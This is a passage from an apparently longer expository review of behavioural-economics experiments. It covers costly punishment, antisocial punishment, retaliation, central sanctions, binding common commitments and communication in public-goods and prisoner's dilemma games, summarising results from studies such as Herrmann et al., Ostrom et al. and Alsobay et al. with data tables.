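In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed the evidence available at the time and found only one experiment in which punishment had raised average earnings. They counted Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment among the others, in which punishment had either lowered earnings or made no significant difference.

In their own experiment, 104 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs rather than groups. After each round, there was a three in four chance of another. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit, and the other player received 2 units in one version of the game or 3 in another. A player who defected took 1 unit from the other player. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

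Adding the option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions when cooperating was worth 2 units to the other player, and from 43 to 60 percent when it was worth 3. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version because the cost of punishment offset the gains from cooperation. The players who punished most earned the least. The most successful players tended to respond to defection by defecting, and none of the top five in the first version ever punished anyone.

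*When Punishment Pays* objects that this design differs from a public-goods game in two important ways. Players had to punish instead of cooperating, whereas in most experiments they punish afterwards, in a separate step. And with only two players, refusing to cooperate already targets the defector, so punishment can add little. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, also used pairs and found something similar. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit. Both experiments are better evidence about two rivals than about a larger group.

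Many experiments may also have found no gain because they were too short. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, using fixed groups of three. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) recount in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* that punishment cost the groups more than it gained them in roughly the first ten rounds of the long game. After that, players kept contributing a lot and rarely had to punish, and their average earnings rose above those of groups without punishment. Balliet and Van Lange calculated that punishment raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations in the 10-round game and 1.95 in the 50-round game.

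The announced ending caused some harm even here. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that in the last rounds, players tried free-riding or punished others when it was too late for anyone to respond.

*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports the same pattern in a newer experiment. Groups that could fine each other earned less than the others in the early rounds, but their earnings then rose steadily. Earnings stayed flat in groups with no way to respond to free-riders.

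Laboratory groups can wait for such gains because everyone receives a fresh endowment each round. Outside the laboratory, early losses may reduce what people can contribute later. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) describe, for example, a band of hunters who weaken each other through punishment, catch less the next day and become weaker still. Since players punish most heavily at the start, such losses could cancel the benefits of a long game.

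### Antisocial punishment

The early experiments took place mostly in western Europe and the United States, where players aim most punishment at free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, again with 20 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.4. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

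In every city, some students punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*. It was uncommon in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in Muscat and Athens, students punished generous contributors about as harshly as free-riders.

Cities differed much less in how they treated free-riders, so antisocial punishment accounts for much of the difference in results. These are the average contributions in nine of the 16 cities, out of 20 tokens:

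| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The increase in contributions was not statistically significant in five of the 16 cities. In the ordinary game, contributions declined over the ten rounds almost everywhere. Punishment usually prevented this decline even in those five cities, but contributions stayed low. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

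Revenge is one likely motive. Across all the cities, students who had received more punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was someone who had contributed more. Some players may also have wanted to finish ahead of the rest, and some may have disliked people whose generosity made them look bad. A player who punishes someone for giving the same modest amount may be trying to raise contributions, although this counts as antisocial under the definition.

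Herrmann and colleagues also compared the results with national surveys and found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. They conclude that private sanctions complement good legal institutions but do not replace them. The link is only a correlation across a few places that differ in many other ways, and one group of students can't represent a whole country.

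Balliet and Van Lange's review of 83 studies, with 7,361 participants from 18 societies, reached a similar conclusion. Punishment raised contributions more in high-trust societies, perhaps because people there agree on what deserves it. One could argue that low-trust societies need punishment more, since people there expect little from others without a penalty, but the review found a smaller effect in those societies. It is not independent confirmation, though, since 15 of its 83 samples come from the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues.

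### Retaliation

In most of these experiments, players who received punishment points could not tell who had assigned them. Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them and may retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis tested the effect of retaliation in an experiment that appeared in its final form in 2008. The first version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis 2004), used Fehr and Gächter's payoffs and price table but added a third stage to each round. In this stage, players learned how many points each group member had given them and could assign points in return. Only players who had received points could take part, so nobody could delay a first attack until it was too late for others to retaliate.

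Among strangers, average contributions rose from 3.8 tokens without punishment to only 4.6 with punishment and retaliation. Twelve other students at the same university played with punishment but no retaliation, and their contributions rose from 6.9 to 10.4, so the weak result was probably not due to differences between British and Swiss students. Contributions also declined steadily among partners who could retaliate. Players punished less because they feared retaliation, but they still spent enough on punishing each other to end up poorer than in the ordinary game.

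These numbers come from a small sample. Only 24 strangers faced retaliation, in two sessions. Contributions rose from 4.0 to 6.8 tokens in one and fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in the other. The result is still plausible, because punishers lose more when others can retaliate, while the benefit of punishing still goes to the whole group. Nikiforakis suggests that fear of retaliation might explain why governments that complained about countries refusing to sign the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took no measures against them. This is only an illustration, and the governments may have had many other reasons.

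### Punishing the wrong person

Players in the usual experiment see exactly what everyone has contributed. Ambrus and Greiner examined what happens when this information is sometimes wrong. They put 339 students in Sydney into fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. Each student had 20 tokens a round and could contribute all of them or none. The MPCR was 0.5, so each player earned 30 tokens in a round if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

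Some groups saw an accurate record. In others, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as "no contribution", while a failure to contribute always appeared correctly. Everyone knew this. The errors affected only what the others saw, not the money in the shared account.

Even when all three members of a group contribute, a 10 percent error rate makes at least one of them look like a free-rider in about 27 percent of rounds (1 − 0.9³).

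Ambrus and Greiner also varied the strength of punishment. A token spent on ordinary punishment cost the target three tokens, up to the amount the target had earned in that round. With strong punishment it cost six tokens, with no such limit. The averages over all 50 rounds were as follows:

| Record | Punishment | Contribution | Points assigned | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
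| Accurate | None | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| Accurate | Ordinary | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| 10% errors | None | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
| 10% errors | Ordinary | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| 10% errors | Strong | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

When the records contained errors, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but reduced average earnings to 19.1 tokens, less than players would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Players used more than twice as many punishment points as they did with accurate records, and they kept punishing throughout the game. Players who were punished despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round.

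Earnings were stable over the second half of the game, which suggests that more rounds would not have helped. Strong punishment brought earnings back to about what they were without punishment, because most players contributed to avoid being punished. But a player could lose a great deal through an error.

When records contained errors, groups earned an average of 22.0 tokens without punishment and 19.1 with ordinary punishment, but each average comes from only 18 to 20 groups and the difference could have been chance. The evidence that errors made ordinary punishment more wasteful is stronger, with groups that used it earning 23.7 tokens when records were accurate and 19.1 when they weren't. Even with accurate records, ordinary punishment did not raise earnings significantly over 50 rounds, so the long-run gain that Gächter, Renner and Sefton found is not guaranteed.

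### When does punishment make groups richer?

These experiments each vary one or two features and hold everything else fixed, so they can't show which features matter most or how they combine. Alsobay and colleagues designed an experiment with 7,100 online participants to answer both questions. They sampled 360 combinations of rules, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. In the first wave, they ran most combinations once. In the second, they ran 40 new combinations 8 to 12 times each to check whether the patterns from the first wave held.

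Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment in the first wave, and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. To measure its effect on earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used *normalized efficiency*, which is 0 if a group earns what it would with no contributions and 1 if it earns what it would with full contributions. In the four-player example, a group with one free-rider scores 0.75 if it doesn't punish the free-rider and 0.41 if it gives the free-rider three punishment points.

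On this measure, punishment made groups poorer on average. Normalized efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The measured effect of punishment varied widely around these averages from game to game. In the first wave, it ranged from a 43 percent gain, from 0.56 to 0.80, to a 44 percent loss, from 0.78 to 0.44. In the second, it ranged from a 29 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. The most extreme figures probably overstate the true range, since the researchers estimate that only about a third of the variation in measured effects reflects real differences between games. The rest is noise expected from small numbers of groups.

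The average loss is also partly due to these players already contributing nearly three quarters of their endowment, which left little room for improvement. Fehr and Gächter's strangers, by contrast, contributed less than a fifth of theirs without punishment. Fining people is more likely to be worth its cost in a group that is failing to cooperate than in one that mostly cooperates.

#### What predicts success

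Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to train a statistical model that predicts a group's earnings with punishment, given the rules of the game and earnings without punishment. They then tested the model on the second wave. To see how much it relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the games and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | How it changes the effect of punishment |
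|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Better results with chat |
| Tokens start in the shared account | 18% | Better if players can withdraw part of their tokens, worse if they must withdraw all or none |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only when players can chat |
| Players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Better results with rewards |
| Damage per coin spent on punishment | About 0% | No clear effect |

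Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other feature, possibly because players can use it to agree on what deserves punishment and who should carry it out. A higher MPCR was also associated with better results, but too weakly to improve the predictions much. Longer games helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people may lose interest in punishing when they see that those who don't punish earn more, or may worry that others will identify them and retaliate.

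Two of Alsobay and colleagues' results conflict with smaller experiments. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that punishment left groups that could not talk better off when the game was long, but their long games lasted 50 rounds, and the longest in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment lasted 30. Ambrus and Greiner found that stronger punishment left groups better off, whereas in Alsobay and colleagues' model, the damage done per coin spent on punishment made almost no difference to the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave on the strength of punishment. An experiment that changes only that strength tests its effect more directly, though the result applies only to the other rules the experiment used.

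#### Why experts predicted no better than laypeople

Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions for the second wave. The model explained 53 percent of the variation in results, and none of the 553 people predicted more accurately. The academics' average prediction explained 2 percent and the laypeople's 5 percent, so both groups did about as well as someone who guessed the average result for every game.

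This is probably because the effect of one rule depends on the others. An expert may know from separate studies that longer games, chat and visible earnings all matter, without knowing what happens in a 20-round game with chat and hidden earnings. Most published experiments change one rule at a time, so they don't show the effect of such combinations.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to experts on punishment. Only six of the academics were contacted directly because they had published on public-goods games, and the other 47 came from a general forecasting platform for social scientists. The academics worked for free, while the laypeople could earn up to $10 for accurate answers. With only 20 pairs of games to predict, the model's advantage over the academics' average was not quite statistically significant.

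#### The limits of an online sample

All the participants came from Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people complete short tasks for pay. They took part once, for small sums, with 45 seconds for each stage of a round. The researchers kept the type of participant constant so that differences in results would come from the rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same rules would work in places where antisocial punishment is common, and Alsobay and colleagues expect their model to predict less well for other populations.

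Players also saw every contribution correctly, so the results don't cover situations like the one in Sydney, where people sometimes punished someone who had done nothing wrong.

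## Do agreed rules, rewards and central sanctions work better?

A weakness of peer punishment is that each member would rather leave the cost of punishing to the others, which economists call the *second-order free-rider problem*. Price (2002) points out that someone who never punishes should end up better off than someone who does.

A *central sanction* is a penalty that comes from a rule or an authority instead of from individual members. Members then don't have to decide each round whether to punish, but someone still has to set up the system and pay for it.

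In an early test in Japan, published in 1986, Toshio Yamagishi had groups of four play 12 rounds. Besides contributing to the public good, players could pay into a fund for a sanctioning system, which fined whoever had contributed least. Paying into the fund was voluntary (Ramalingam, 2014, *An individualistic approach to institution formation*), so a selfish player might have left that to the others too. Contributions were still 0.61 standard deviations higher with the system than without it, according to *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011).

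People may find it easier to sustain a sanctioning fund than direct contributions, because a small fund can deter a lot of free-riding. *The social leverage effect* (2024) models a related idea mathematically. In its model, concern for reputation is too weak to make people cooperate directly but can support an institution that makes them cooperate.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which players chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Other players imposed the sanctions, so the experiment tested whether people would submit to sanctions voluntarily, but not a central authority. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it in seven European laboratories and reported the original results beside their own in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*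 (2023).

The original 84 participants played 30 rounds in sets of 12. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and shared it among that group's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, members could spend these on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If nobody used sanctions, a player earned 40 tokens in a round when nobody contributed and 52 when everyone contributed fully.

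| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share of players, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Players could see the average earnings in both groups before choosing which to join. Those in the group with sanctions earned less over the first few rounds but more on average after round five, and by the end nearly everyone had joined that group.

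Lo Iacono and colleagues recruited 1,008 people across seven laboratories. In five of the laboratories, a large majority ended up in the group with sanctions, where they contributed and earned significantly more. The results in Oxford and Warsaw were similar but weaker. Only 64 percent of the Oxford players had chosen sanctions by the last round, and the difference in earnings was not statistically significant in either city. Unlike the original players, who were initially reluctant, more than half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round.

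Players chose their own group, so the few who stayed in the one without sanctions may have been unusually selfish. The gap between the groups therefore probably overstates the effect sanctions would have on the same people. Players also had a reason to join the sanctioned group that many public goods don't provide, because outsiders got nothing from its pot. A country that stays out of a climate treaty, by contrast, still benefits from other countries' emission cuts.

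### Founding a body that binds only its members

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested organisations whose members' contributions also benefited outsiders. The players, 164 students in Amsterdam, stayed in the same groups of four for 20 rounds and each received 20 tokens a round. In the main version, each player first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a unanimous vote. Members split its cost of 2 tokens, and outsiders could contribute as little as they liked to the public good.

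With an MPCR of 0.4, and outsiders who contribute nothing, the earnings are these:

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three members are enough to make the organisation worthwhile, since each earns 23.3 tokens rather than the 20 they would earn without it. But the fourth player earns 44 by staying out and only 31.5 by joining. So if everyone cares only about money, a likely outcome is an organisation of three with one free-rider.

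Groups rarely formed an organisation that left a player out. They formed an organisation in 43 percent of rounds, and 79 of those 95 organisations included all four players. When exactly three players volunteered, they went ahead only 15 times out of 65. When they refused, each of the three gave up 3.3 tokens and the outsider missed out on 24.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. But the players were going to meet again, so they may have refused in order to push the fourth player into joining next time. Either motive would make partial agreements fragile. Full agreements became more reliable with practice. In the last five rounds, when all four players volunteered, the agreement went ahead 94 percent of the time.

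Being able to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens. Normalized efficiency, which is 0 with no contributions and 1 with full contributions, rose from 0.25 to 0.51 after deducting the organisation's costs. With an MPCR of 0.65, players contributed 12.4 tokens without this option and 14.1 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. When these groups failed to form an organisation, they contributed only 8.5 tokens, so a failed attempt may have discouraged some players from contributing voluntarily.

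### Voting and expulsion

Other experiments let a whole group vote on rules that bind everyone. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite two of them as evidence that groups may cooperate more when they organise themselves.

In an experiment published in 2010, Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher let groups choose whether members could reward or punish each other. Groups cooperated more under rules they had chosen than when the experimenters imposed the same rules. The groups usually voted for rewards, although punishment was better at keeping contributions high.

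Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) let groups vote for *formal sanctions* (automatic fines that the group paid to set up), *informal sanctions* (peer punishment) or no sanctions. Groups chose informal sanctions surprisingly often, and their votes depended on the cost of the formal system. Voting also made informal sanctions more efficient, and it did the same for formal fines too small to deter a selfish player. Voting may help by showing conditional cooperators that others intend to contribute.

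A group can also expel free-riders. Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2005) tested this with 128 people in the United States, who played 15 rounds in groups of 16 and could vote to remove members. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of the endowment. Balliet and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.96 standard deviations, but the plausible range is 0.12 to 1.80 because there were so few groups. Expulsion is a threat only if the group can stop former members from enjoying what it produces, or can take away something else they value.

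### Binding everyone to the same minimum

All these systems need somebody to penalise free-riders or keep them out. A *common commitment* changes what players negotiate about. In its simplest form, each player proposes a contribution, and the lowest proposal becomes binding on everyone.

Suppose that four players have 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Three propose 20 tokens and the fourth proposes 5.

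| The fourth player's proposal | If each player is bound by their own proposal | If all are bound by the lowest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | The fourth earns 41, the others 26 | All earn 23 |
| 20 tokens | All earn 32 | All earn 32 |

If the fourth player raises their proposal from 5 to 20, they lose 9 tokens under individual pledges but gain 9 under the common commitment, because there the change raises everyone's contribution. If somebody else has made a lower proposal, raising one's own changes nothing. Proposing 20 therefore never leaves a player worse off than proposing less, and no one can take advantage of a generous proposal.

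Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared negotiating a uniform minimum contribution with negotiating individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement, or a complex common commitment, as in the Kyoto Protocol. Each group of four players used one of these approaches. Players negotiated over a computer network, were paid based on their decisions and never saw the word "climate", according to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. The uniform minimum worked substantially better than either alternative.

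This result is more impressive because the players were not all in the same position, and a uniform minimum is hardest to agree on when people's interests differ. If one of the four players in the example had an MPCR of only 0.2, that player would get back just 0.8 tokens when everyone contributed one, and so would do best by proposing a minimum of zero. The lowest-proposal rule would then set the minimum at zero for the whole group, unless the others excluded that player or offered compensation.

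Schmidt and Ockenfels also made the resulting contract binding. Players could hold out for a weak agreement, but they could not sign a strong one and then break it.

### How large are the effects?

Balliet and colleagues combined 187 results from 76 papers on rewards and punishment. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). For example, if contributions have a standard deviation of 5 tokens, a *d* of 0.70 means the incentive raises the average by 3.5 tokens. This puts experiments with different endowments on the same scale.

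The average effect size (*d*) was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant. If contributions follow a bell curve, about 76 percent of people facing punishment contribute more than the average person without it, and about 69 percent of people who can earn rewards contribute more than the average person who can't. Both worked better in repeated games (0.87 for punishment and 0.81 for rewards) than in games people played once (0.32 and 0.16). The effect of rewards in games played once could have been zero.

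These figures measure cooperation, not what players have left after paying for the incentives. Rewards have an advantage on that second measure because, at the rates in the migration experiment, a token spent on a reward moves to another player, whereas a token spent on punishment destroys four tokens in all.

Central punishment at first appeared to have a smaller effect than peer punishment (*d* = 0.55 versus 0.78). But central systems were usually free to administer, and incentives had larger effects when they cost the people using them. After accounting for this and other differences, Balliet and colleagues found no detectable effect of centralisation. Because central systems were so often free, it is hard to separate the effects of cost and centralisation, and the analysis could have missed a real difference in either direction.

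Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, analysed a much larger body of work, with 2,340 estimates of cooperation from six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. Of the rules they examined, sanctions (including rewards) and communication increased cooperation the most. Features such as whether players were in equal positions or moved at the same time made no clear difference.

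The results in *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* imply that in a group that would otherwise cooperate half the time, sanctions would raise the rate to about 61 percent and communication to about 63 percent. These estimates come from comparing different studies, which may differ in other ways. However, Jin and colleagues also analysed 909 comparisons within studies, where experimenters had changed the rule themselves, and reached largely the same conclusions.

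### Who enforces the rules?

In most experiments on central sanctions, the experimenter enforces the rules and enforcement cannot fail. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, a computer automatically contributed on behalf of every member of an organisation. In extra sessions with 52 people, members could instead contribute less and take a penalty. They learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar. However, the penalty was still certain and always large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Members could not hide a violation, refuse to pay the penalty or leave once the organisation existed.

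Real enforcers may also have their own interests. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested what happens when enforcers profit from punishing. In its experiments, which did not use a public-goods game, one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first.

In the first experiment, with 950 people, players shared less often when they knew that the punisher would receive a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher at all. Unpaid punishers made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 12 rounds, showed what the bonus did to the punishers:

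| How often punishers took money | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| From players who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| From players who shared equally | 8% | 23% |

Paid punishers punished selfish players more often, but they also punished more people who had done nothing wrong. At these rates, with a $10 penalty, keeping everything earned a player $5.70 more than sharing when punishers were unpaid, and $5.10 more when they were paid. Sharing therefore meant giving up slightly less money when punishers were paid, yet players shared less. They did so from the first round with paid punishers, before experiencing any punishment.

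Alam and Rai argue that people normally learn from punishment what others consider wrong, and that a bonus makes this less clear because the punisher may simply want the money. In a third experiment, they programmed the punisher to penalise every selfish choice and no fair ones. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but players who believed that the punisher was paid still shared less than the others. Limiting the punisher's powers was more effective. Sharing increased, especially with paid punishers, when players knew in advance that punishers could take money only from people who had kept everything.

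People did not foresee the problem. Alam and Rai asked 399 participants in the second player's position to choose the conditions that would earn them the most money. The largest share, 42.5 percent, chose a paid punisher.

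## Why does talking help when nobody is bound by it?

Fines, rewards and binding minimums change what a player earns by free-riding, but unenforced promises don't. They are *cheap talk*, communication that is free and binds nobody, so in theory selfish players should ignore them. If the four players in the earlier example each promise to contribute all 20 of their tokens, any one of them can still earn 44 tokens instead of 32 by being the only one to break the promise. A selfish player would make the promise even while planning to break it, because it might persuade the others to contribute, so the others should learn nothing from it.

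Few treatments raise cooperation as much as talking. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that talking raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. A later review of incentives by Balliet and his colleagues estimated the effect of punishment at 0.70 and of rewards at 0.51, but the two reviews cover different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

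Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect on cooperation (1.21) than written messages (0.46). The effect of communication was also larger in larger groups. Whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no significant difference.

### Promises with and without fines

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) is the best-known comparison of talk and sanctions. In its common-pool game, each of eight players divides tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, whose return per token falls as the group puts more in. The group earns the most if it puts in 36 tokens in total, but selfish players would put in 64, so overusing the resource is this game's equivalent of free-riding.

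*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarises the results for players with 25 tokens each. Earnings here are the group's gain from the resource over the safe investment, as a share of the maximum possible gain. The defection rate is how often players put more into the resource than the group had agreed.

| What players could do | Share of maximum | After fees and fines | Defection rate |
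|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | −3% | −3% | – |
| Fine each other | 39% | No gain left | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% | – |
| Meet and agree on their own fines | 93% | About 90% | 4% |
| Meet, but reach no such agreement | 56% | 56% | 42% |

Groups with repeated discussion first played ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they talked face to face, agreed on what to do, and returned to their terminals to decide in private. After each round they learned only the group's total, so they could tell whether anyone had broken the agreement, but not who.

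At a defection rate of 13 percent, all eight players would have kept their word in only about a third of rounds (0.87⁸) if they broke promises independently. The agreements survived because players responded to a breach by scolding the unknown offender ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon") rather than abandoning the agreement. Offenders tended to return to the promised amount. In a version with only 10 tokens per player, where there was less to gain from cheating, players broke their agreements in just 19 of 368 decisions and earned close to the maximum.

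Fines alone raised earnings, but the fees and fines used up the gain. One discussion followed by fines left groups slightly better off than repeated discussion without fines. Four of six groups chose to set the fines themselves, and these groups did best.

The two groups that met but reached no agreement come closest to showing what one discussion achieves without fines. They earned far more than groups that never talked, but had by far the highest defection rate. It is hard to know how much of that defection the lack of fines caused, because a group whose members don't intend to cooperate may also be less likely to agree on fines. The players in all six groups had also taken part in earlier experiments, so they may have been better at the game than the players in the other rows.

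Talk can also work better than a weakly enforced rule. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran a similar game with people from ten Colombian villages who depended on local resources. In five villages, the players could talk. In the other five, a rule limited everyone to the amount that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. Players with only the rule took more from the resource than those who could talk.

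### Faces, words and numbers

In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) tested which parts of a conversation matter. Students at Brown University played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 10 experimental dollars a round and an MPCR of 0.4. Some groups talked face to face once, for five minutes before the first round. Others used an anonymous chat room before the first, fourth and seventh rounds. A third set could only type in numbers. Before every round, they posted possible contributions and could keep changing them until time ran out.

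The experimenters banned threats and offers of side payments in every conversation. Players saw what each member had contributed, but the computer reshuffled the players' labels every round, so even those who had met in person couldn't track anyone's contributions from round to round. A player earned $10 a round if nobody contributed and $16 if everyone contributed fully.

| | Average contribution | Last-round contribution | Average earnings |
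|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no punishment | 4.75 | 1.94 | 12.85 |
| Numbers only | 4.68 | 1.95 | 12.89 |
| Punishment only | 6.93 | 6.10 | 12.52 |
| Chat room | 8.14 | 5.21 | 14.88 |
| Chat room and punishment | 9.59 | 8.75 | 14.93 |
| Face to face | 9.62 | 7.81 | 15.77 |
| Face to face and punishment | 9.77 | 8.94 | 15.74 |

Five minutes of conversation nearly eliminated free-riding for nine rounds. Adding punishment made no significant difference to groups that had met in person. Among groups that had talked in a chat room, it raised contributions, but the cost of punishing cancelled out the gain.

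The chat groups contributed most right after each chat, and then their contributions fell. They averaged 9.3 in the first round and 7.8 by the third. The second chat raised the average to 9.4, but it fell to 6.9 by the sixth round. The third chat raised it to 9.0, and with no further chats it dropped to 5.2 in the last round. So written agreements lost their effect within a few rounds unless players renewed them, whereas the face-to-face groups met once and gave almost everything through round nine.

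The gap between chat and face-to-face groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but only eight groups met in person and twelve used chat. All the players were also students at the same university and sat in the same room, so even the chat partners were not complete strangers. In other experiments, Jeannette Brosig and her colleagues found that video conferences raised contributions substantially, and concluded that tone of voice and facial expressions explain much of the effect of talking.

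Exchanging numbers had no effect. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) describes similar results from other experiments. Chen and Komorita (1994) found no benefit from letting players state their intended contributions, and Wilson and Sell (1997) found that such signals led to lower contributions than no communication. This may be because a number is not clearly a promise. Bochet and colleagues' instructions called the numbers "possible assignments", and the numbers disappeared from the screen before players made their real decisions. Players also could not say that they meant their numbers or ask whether others did.

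### What talking changes

#### Understanding the game

In a study of 216 villagers in northern Namibia, Hoenow and Pourviseh found that discussing the game improved people's understanding of it, but that this could not explain why they cooperated more. A good explanation should make anyone who was contributing by mistake give less, because contributing loses a player money.

Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, reports on his own experiments, in which groups shared a resource that regrew slowly. Groups preserved the resource better when they spent more of their discussion on how to reach a decision, and less well when they spent more of it on information about the game. This doesn't prove that explanations are useless, because confused groups may have needed to talk about the rules for longer. Understanding the game probably matters more with shared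 resources than in public-goods games, because players have to work out how much the group can safely take.

#### Feeling part of a group

People may also become more generous towards those they have talked to, whatever they talked about. To test this, Hoenow and Pourviseh had some groups discuss an unrelated topic before learning that there would be a game, so they could not make promises about it. These groups still cooperated more than groups that hadn't talked, though less than groups that discussed the game.

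Both kinds of conversation helped mainly when group members were not already close, perhaps because friends and relatives already trust each other. The villagers came from small communities, so talking did more than show them who else was in the group.

Earlier results conflict on whether unrelated conversation affects cooperation. In 1977, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups estimate how incomes were distributed in an American state, and found no effect. Bouas and Komorita also found none in 1996, when groups reached agreement on a different issue that mattered to them. Kurzban found an effect in 2001, even with computer messages. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that some of these designs were awkward for the players, who already knew about the game but were not allowed to mention it.

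#### Expecting others to contribute

People might instead contribute more after talking because they expect more from the others, as the evidence on conditional cooperation suggests. In Namibia, however, talking barely changed what people expected their group members to give. Hoenow and Pourviseh suspect that people contributed more because they felt obliged to keep their word.

Conversations that exclude some members provide a different test, because those members have promised nothing. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025), in *Communication among selected members improves cooperation in a social dilemma*, had 186 Japanese students play 20 rounds in fixed groups of six with an MPCR of 0.4. After the tenth round, some groups talked face to face for five minutes. In others, only three members, drawn by lot, went off to talk while the rest stayed at their computers. The remaining groups took a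 five-minute break.

Over the last ten rounds, groups in which three members had talked contributed more than groups in which nobody had talked, but less than groups in which everyone had. Even the members left out of the conversation contributed more than players in groups that only took a break. They had no promise to keep, so they must have been responding to what they expected of the others or to the higher contributions they saw after each round.

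Kitakaji and colleagues had asked the students to divide imaginary money with a stranger, and used the answers to classify them. Students who cared about joint or equal outcomes contributed more after a partial conversation whether or not they had taken part in it, while those who mainly cared about their own outcomes did so only if they had taken part.

#### Keeping a promise

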